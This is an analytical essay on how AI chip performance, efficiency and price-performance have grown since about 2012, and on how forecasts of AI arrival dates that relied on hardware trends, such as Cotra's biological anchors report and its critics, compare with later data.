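In his slides, Dally puts the gain in peak inference speed from Nvidia's K20X of 2012 to its B200 of 2024 at 5,000-fold. He breaks this gain into factors that multiply, so they are easier to compare as doublings.

| Source | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | 5.0 |
| Complex instructions, such as matrix multiplication | 12.5 | 3.6 |
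| Manufacturing, from 28 nm to 4 nm | 3 | 1.6 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 |
| More silicon | 2 | 1.0 |
| All together | 4,800 | 12.2 |

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero, which helps only if developers have forced about half the weights to be zero. The table has no row for extra power because it overlaps with the other rows, since the second half of the silicon, for instance, also needs electricity. Dally puts the efficiency gain at 1,250-fold, so the newer chip must use about four times the power, which accounts for roughly two of the 12 doublings.

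Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) contains an earlier version of the breakdown, which ended with the H100 and a total gain of 1,000-fold. Comparing the two versions shows how Nvidia made the B200 five times as fast as the H100. Moving to 4-bit numbers doubled the speed, joining two large chips doubled it again, and better manufacturing contributed only about 20 percent. Dally gave a similar account in June 2026, according to a summary of his talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

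These are a manufacturer's figures for peak speed, and real programs reach lower speeds. They still support Esmaeilzadeh's view that specialization and tolerance of error could achieve far more than better transistors alone.

### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff argued that the gains from specialization would run out as well. There are only so many ways to arrange a given computation on a given number of transistors, so accelerators should stop improving soon after transistors do. To measure designers' contribution, they divided each chip's total improvement by the improvement expected from its transistors alone.

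Their clearest case is Bitcoin mining, which repeatedly computes one fixed function. Between late 2012 and mid-2016, the speed of mining chips per unit of area rose 510-fold. Transistor improvements accounted for a factor of 307, and better design for only the remaining factor of 1.7. GPUs running video games showed the same pattern. Their frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold, with better design contributing a factor of between 1.0 and 1.6.

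Fuchs and Wentzlaff then projected the remaining gains, assuming that 5 nm would be the last process node and that the largest GPU would measure 815 mm² and use 345 W. Graphics performance would improve by another 1.4 to 2.5 times, and the performance of image-recognition networks on FPGAs by 2.1 to 3.4 times. They warned that the FPGA projection was less certain because they had only four years of data on a young field.

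Fuchs and Wentzlaff's physical assumptions soon failed. Rubin uses a 3 nm process, AMD's Venice uses a 2 nm one, and Rubin's power is five to seven times the limit they assumed. Neural networks also turned out very differently from Bitcoin mining. In Dally's breakdown, manufacturing and extra silicon account for a factor of six, which leaves a factor of about 800 for what Fuchs and Wentzlaff count as design. A likely reason for the difference is that a Bitcoin hash is useless unless every bit is right, so mining chips could never use the shorter, less precise numbers that neural networks tolerate.

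That source of gains is nearly exhausted, however. Designers can halve the width of a 4-bit number only twice more. In Dally's most efficient matrix instruction, overhead is already less than a fifth of the useful work, so eliminating it would save little.

Rubin is an early test because it uses 4-bit numbers, as the B200 did. Nvidia advertises a fivefold gain over the previous generation, from 10 to 50 quadrillion operations per second, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026). However, only the higher figure counts sparsity. HWCooling points out that the B200 reaches 20 with sparsity, so the gain is 2.5-fold with sparsity and 3.5-fold without it. Power has roughly doubled from about 1,000 W, so performance per watt has grown 1.1 to 1.9 times in about two years, compared with the 3.3 times that Dally's 12-year average would have given.

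One generation is too little evidence of a slowdown, and Rubin's power figures are unofficial. Dally expects another tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. Still, the wall argument looks stronger for the next decade than it was for the last one.

### Where power runs out

Chips now use many times the 2011 model's 125 W, and the harder limits are often outside the chip. For example, Google switched off the K80's boost mode, which could raise the clock from 560 to 875 MHz. Using it would have meant providing power and cooling as if every card were always boosted, and fitting fewer cards into each server.

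The same problem arises on a larger scale in racks, the cabinets that hold servers. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs, which at the reported figures need 130 to 166 kW, excluding other processors, networking and cooling. In a data centre, one megawatt can supply about 555 GPUs in the efficient mode or 435 in the fast one. If the efficient mode slows each GPU by less than 22 percent, the site gets more work done by running more GPUs in that mode. The Purdue group made the same argument about slow cores.

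A datasheet from PNY, which sells Nvidia hardware, rates the new systems by how many tokens (pieces of text) they produce per second for each megawatt. This suggests that buyers are short of electricity, though marketing material can't prove it.

Efficiency has improved more slowly than demand for computation has grown. Dally estimates that the computation used to train a leading model grew ten-million-fold in 12 years. Dividing that by his 1,250-fold gain in efficiency gives an 8,000-fold increase in energy. The true increase is probably larger, because training rarely uses the 4-bit numbers and sparsity that his efficiency figure is based on.

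### Who paid for smaller transistors

Esmaeilzadeh feared that nobody would pay for new process nodes once general-purpose processors stopped getting much faster. The PC market did weaken. By 2019, shipments of x86 chips had been falling by almost 10 percent a year since their 2011 peak. But other customers had different reasons to want the new transistors. Phone makers designed their own chips and cared about size and battery life as much as speed. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that Bitcoin miners moved from 110 nm to 28 nm in 15 months because mining profits had come to depend on the cost of electricity.

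AI companies are now among the customers for the newest nodes, even though manufacturing contributed only a factor of three to Dally's 5,000-fold gain. One reason is that data centres have limited power. The power savings of TSMC's 2 nm process could let a data centre with a fixed electricity supply run 33 to 43 percent more chips of the same performance.

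## AI forecasts that rested on hardware trends

Long before 2013, forecasters were using the price of computation to predict when AI would arrive. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* gives many examples. In 1978 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected hardware equal to a human brain to be cheap within ten years. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029, mostly by extending hardware trends. If dark silicon slowed the fall in prices, forecasts of this kind would put AI's arrival decades later.

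### How a hardware trend becomes a date

The forecaster estimates how much computation human-level AI would need for each dollar spent, and compares this with what a dollar buys today. The remaining input is a growth rate for price-performance, the computation bought per dollar. Together these give the waiting time:

years = log(computation needed per dollar ÷ computation available per dollar) ÷ log(1 + annual growth rate)

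If hardware in 2013 fell short by a factor of 1,000, closing the gap would take about ten doublings in price-performance. At one doubling every 18 months, that would take 15 years, until 2028. At the optimistic rate Esmaeilzadeh gave MIRI, 23 percent a year, it would take 33 years, until 2046. At his conservative rate of 14 percent, it would take 53 years, until 2066.

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimates when hardware that matches a human brain could compete on price with a person earning $100 an hour. Over three years, that wage would pay for $2.6 million of hardware. To match a brain at that price, a dollar would have to buy between 4 billion and 130 billion operations per second. Cheap hardware in 2017 offered somewhere between 0.3 billion and 30 billion. With growth of 16 percent a year, hardware would reach the required level between 14 years before 2017 and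 41 years after it. The estimate depends heavily on the growth rate, since at 78 percent a year, the fastest rate AI Impacts considered, the 41 years would shrink to under 11.

But Esmaeilzadeh's rates should not be used in this formula, because they describe the speed of a single chip with fixed area and power. If a manufacturer halves the price of a chip, the chip's price-performance doubles but its speed stays the same. A company training an AI system can also connect thousands of chips, and its programs are far more parallel than those in the 2011 model.

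### What MIRI and others made of dark silicon

In a passing remark in their 2014 essay *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber wrote that dark silicon "may slow" the growth of computations per dollar. The essay gives counterexamples to claims like Kurzweil's that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace", which Muehlhauser kept finding that people took literally. Processor clock speeds stopped rising exponentially in 2004, memory per dollar was growing more slowly than before, and hard drives stopped getting cheaper after floods in Thailand destroyed factories in 2011. Real chips fell well short of the clock speeds Kurzweil had projected from the 2002 ITRS roadmap.

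Muehlhauser and Rieber agreed with Kurzweil, though, that computations per dollar had so far grown exponentially. They did not estimate how large a slowdown dark silicon might cause, or give a new date for AI.

Muehlhauser was reluctant to use hardware trends to predict when AI would arrive. In May 2013, before the interview, he had listed an end to Moore's law among the events that could upset AI forecasts. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a study for Open Philanthropy, called hardware extrapolations "of very limited usefulness". Estimates of how much computation the brain performs differed by many orders of magnitude, and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to thought that software would be the bottleneck. He was 70 percent confident that machines able to do most human jobs were between 10 and 120 years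 away.

Another item on his 2013 list was "a tipping point in development incentives". Two years later, Muehlhauser thought it might already be happening, because AI products had become good enough that even small improvements were worth large sums, which drew in more investment. This turned out to matter more for AI than any change in Moore's law.

Other writers drew firmer conclusions from the chip slowdown. The blog post *Limits of Superintelligence* (2016) assumed that machine intelligence was proportional to the number of transistors and argued that the end of Moore's law "does slow down AI progress significantly". Slashdot's *Will the End of Moore's Law Halt AI Progress?* reported Eric Holloway's argument that AI's power came more from Moore's law than from AI technology, and that its expansion would come "to a fast halt".

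### Measuring the price of computation

The slowdown did show up in prices. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015, later updated) found that computation per dollar had grown tenfold roughly every four years over the previous quarter century. In data from about 2011 to 2017, the rate had slowed to tenfold every 10 to 16 years. AI Impacts measured this using both hardware's theoretical peak speed on 32-bit numbers and scores on PassMark, a general benchmark.

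The recent rate is equivalent to 15 to 26 percent a year, which is close to the 14 to 23 percent in the interview, though partly by coincidence. Still, someone who had used Esmaeilzadeh's rates to predict growth in general-purpose computation per dollar would have been fairly accurate for several years.

The data were poor. Grace (2017), who led the work at AI Impacts, called the investigation "cursed" and found conflicting numbers everywhere. She pointed out that errors that hardly matter on a chart covering ten or fifteen orders of magnitude can hide several years of recent progress. She still thought the slowdown was probably real.

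According to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), developers usually train AI with numbers shorter than 32 bits, so 32-bit speed is the wrong measure for AI. The research organisation Epoch AI has since measured the chips that AI companies buy. It multiplies each chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works on, then divides the total for all chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, this figure grew by about 49 percent a year after inflation (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent). At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, not much slower than the 18 months that Esmaeilzadeh gave for transistors.

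Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But growth also averaged 49 percent a year over the nine years between Nvidia's P100 and its GB300, which went on sale in 2025. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance, or 37 times as much per dollar.

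Epoch gives a chip no higher score for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so a developer who can use the shorter numbers gains more than 49 percent a year. Epoch's other choices make the hardware look better than it is in use, because the figures are for peak speed, leave out electricity, and price Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made.

### Cotra's forecast and its critics

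In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made the best-known forecast of this type. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI has published a guide to her method.

Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms. Her estimates ranged from about 10²⁸ operations, if training resembles a human childhood, to about 10⁴¹, if it resembles the whole of evolution since the first neurons. She gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how much data a neural network the size of the brain would need.

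She then forecast when anyone could pay for it. She assumed the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of about a million. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP, and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. Her estimate of the probability that training would be affordable passed 50 percent in 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

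In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett argued that Cotra assumed the price of computing would fall too quickly. It had halved only about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, a slowdown he attributed to the end of Dennard scaling. Cotra knew about the slowdown but chose a faster rate because the older trend had lasted much longer and survived several changes of technology, and because Nvidia's A100 had improved so much on its predecessor. Barnett found these reasons weak and thought there was about an 80 percent chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic.

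One reader replied to Barnett that the relevant price is that of computation for large AI training runs, which specialized chips and lower-precision numbers could bring down faster than the price of computation in general. Another raised a version of Esmaeilzadeh's economic worry, arguing that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years while the world economy takes perhaps 25 years to double, so one factory would cost a year's world output by about 2080. A third answered that factories also produce more as they get more expensive, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady.

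Barnett's larger complaint was that Cotra had used single numbers for prices, spending and algorithms, which made her final range too narrow. He concluded that AI might well come later. But another reader pointed out that more uncertainty also raises the chance that it comes early.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered rival estimates in a tournament. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the answers of its superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) into Cotra's model. Their forecasts implied that hardware prices would halve every 4.1 years and that spending on the largest training run would double only every 8.4 years, and they expected that run to cost $35 million in 2024. These inputs moved the model's median date from 2050 to about 2090. Spending made the largest difference, followed by hardware prices. The tournament asked about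 widely used processors at retail prices, so the forecasters had no reason to allow for improvements specific to AI.

The table applies each rate to the same 1,000-fold shortfall. The two rates from the 2011 model are for speed per chip, but the table uses them as price-performance rates.

| Source of the rate | Growth per year | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 18 months | 59% | 15 |
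| Epoch AI, AI chips bought 2023–2025 | 49% | 17 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 32% | 25 |
| 2011 model, optimistic | 23% | 33 |
| Barnett's 3.5-year halving | 22% | 35 |
| AI Impacts, about 2011–2017 | 15–26% | 30–48 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 18% | 41 |
| 2011 model, conservative | 14% | 53 |

AI hardware has so far improved faster than Cotra assumed and more than twice as fast as Barnett expected. But Cotra's forecast covered half a century, and Barnett may still be right about the later decades.

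### What the retrospectives found

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) examines why Cotra's date now looks about twenty years too late. It relies on John Crox's 2025 review of a later model by Tom Davidson. Davidson kept Cotra's method of estimating the computation required and added the effect of AI speeding up its own development (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). This moved the median only to 2043.

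Crox compared both forecasts with Epoch's data. Cotra and Davidson were close on hardware prices and on companies' willingness to spend. They left out the growing length of training runs and badly underestimated progress in algorithms, which made training about 3 times as efficient each year instead of the 1.3 times they expected. "Effective compute", meaning computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold they expected. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the result was 2030.

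By these figures, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error, measured in doublings. Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this input. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. Alexander argues that progress on this task was instead slower, because matching an old network is easy and researchers had already found most of the savings.

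The blogger Nostalgebraist had criticized the report as little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. He had also mentioned, almost in passing, that its forecast for algorithms had very little basis, and Alexander thinks this was the criticism that mattered.

### Where the extra computation came from

Training computation is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each and the length of the run. Epoch AI found that it grew four- to fivefold a year for leading models after 2018. Epoch AI attributes about 40 percent of that growth to more chips per run and nearly all the rest to faster chips and longer runs. The performance of the largest AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus could repeat the two-week training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in under two hours.

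Estimating how much of the growth came from spending is rougher, because the available figures cover different years. Crox's comparison puts the growth of training computation at 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the growth in computing power used for the largest runs at 2.4-fold a year, which leaves 1.5-fold for longer runs. Dividing the 2.4 by the yearly gain in price-performance gives 1.6-fold for spending.

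| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.5 | 17% |
| Higher spending on hardware | 1.6 | 20% |
| Longer training runs | 1.5 | 17% |
| Better algorithms | 3.0 | 46% |
| All together | about 10.7 | 100% |

The price of using AI has also fallen quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with leading models falls five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold reduction takes three to four years. Hardware that improves by 50% a year can explain only a small part of this.

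Some of these sources will run out. Epoch thinks training runs of more than a year are unlikely, and once runs stop getting longer, growth would fall to about 2.4-fold a year unless developers add chips faster. Nvidia's total installed computing power is growing 2.3-fold a year, so the largest runs cannot outgrow it for long without taking a larger share of the world's chips. There is no sign yet that growth is stopping. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

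### What a longer timeline would have missed

By late 2026 AI could do work that hardware-based forecasts had placed much further off. In November the evaluation organisation METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the limit had been about an hour. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also from November 2026, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nobody can score that forecast or Cotra's date yet, but 2066 has become hard to defend as a central estimate.

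A reader who had lengthened their AI timelines because of dark silicon would have been right that general-purpose chips were improving more slowly. Their mistake would have been to assume the same slowdown for AI hardware, and then to base their forecast date on hardware prices.

The second error was larger. Alexander describes the distance in Cotra's model as about twelve orders of magnitude. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute covers it in just under 12 years. If AI chips had improved by only 14 percent a year, as in the conservative forecast, and nothing else had changed, effective compute would still have grown 8.2-fold a year and covered the distance in about 13 years. Dark silicon would have delayed AI by a year and a half, compared with 38 years under the simple formula, with its 1,000-fold shortfall.

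The assumption that nothing else changes is optimistic. Companies might have spent less on chips that barely improved, and limited electricity would have held them back sooner. Spending also can't grow faster than the economy forever. If AI still falls short when spending levels off, hardware prices will affect the date more than they have since 2013.
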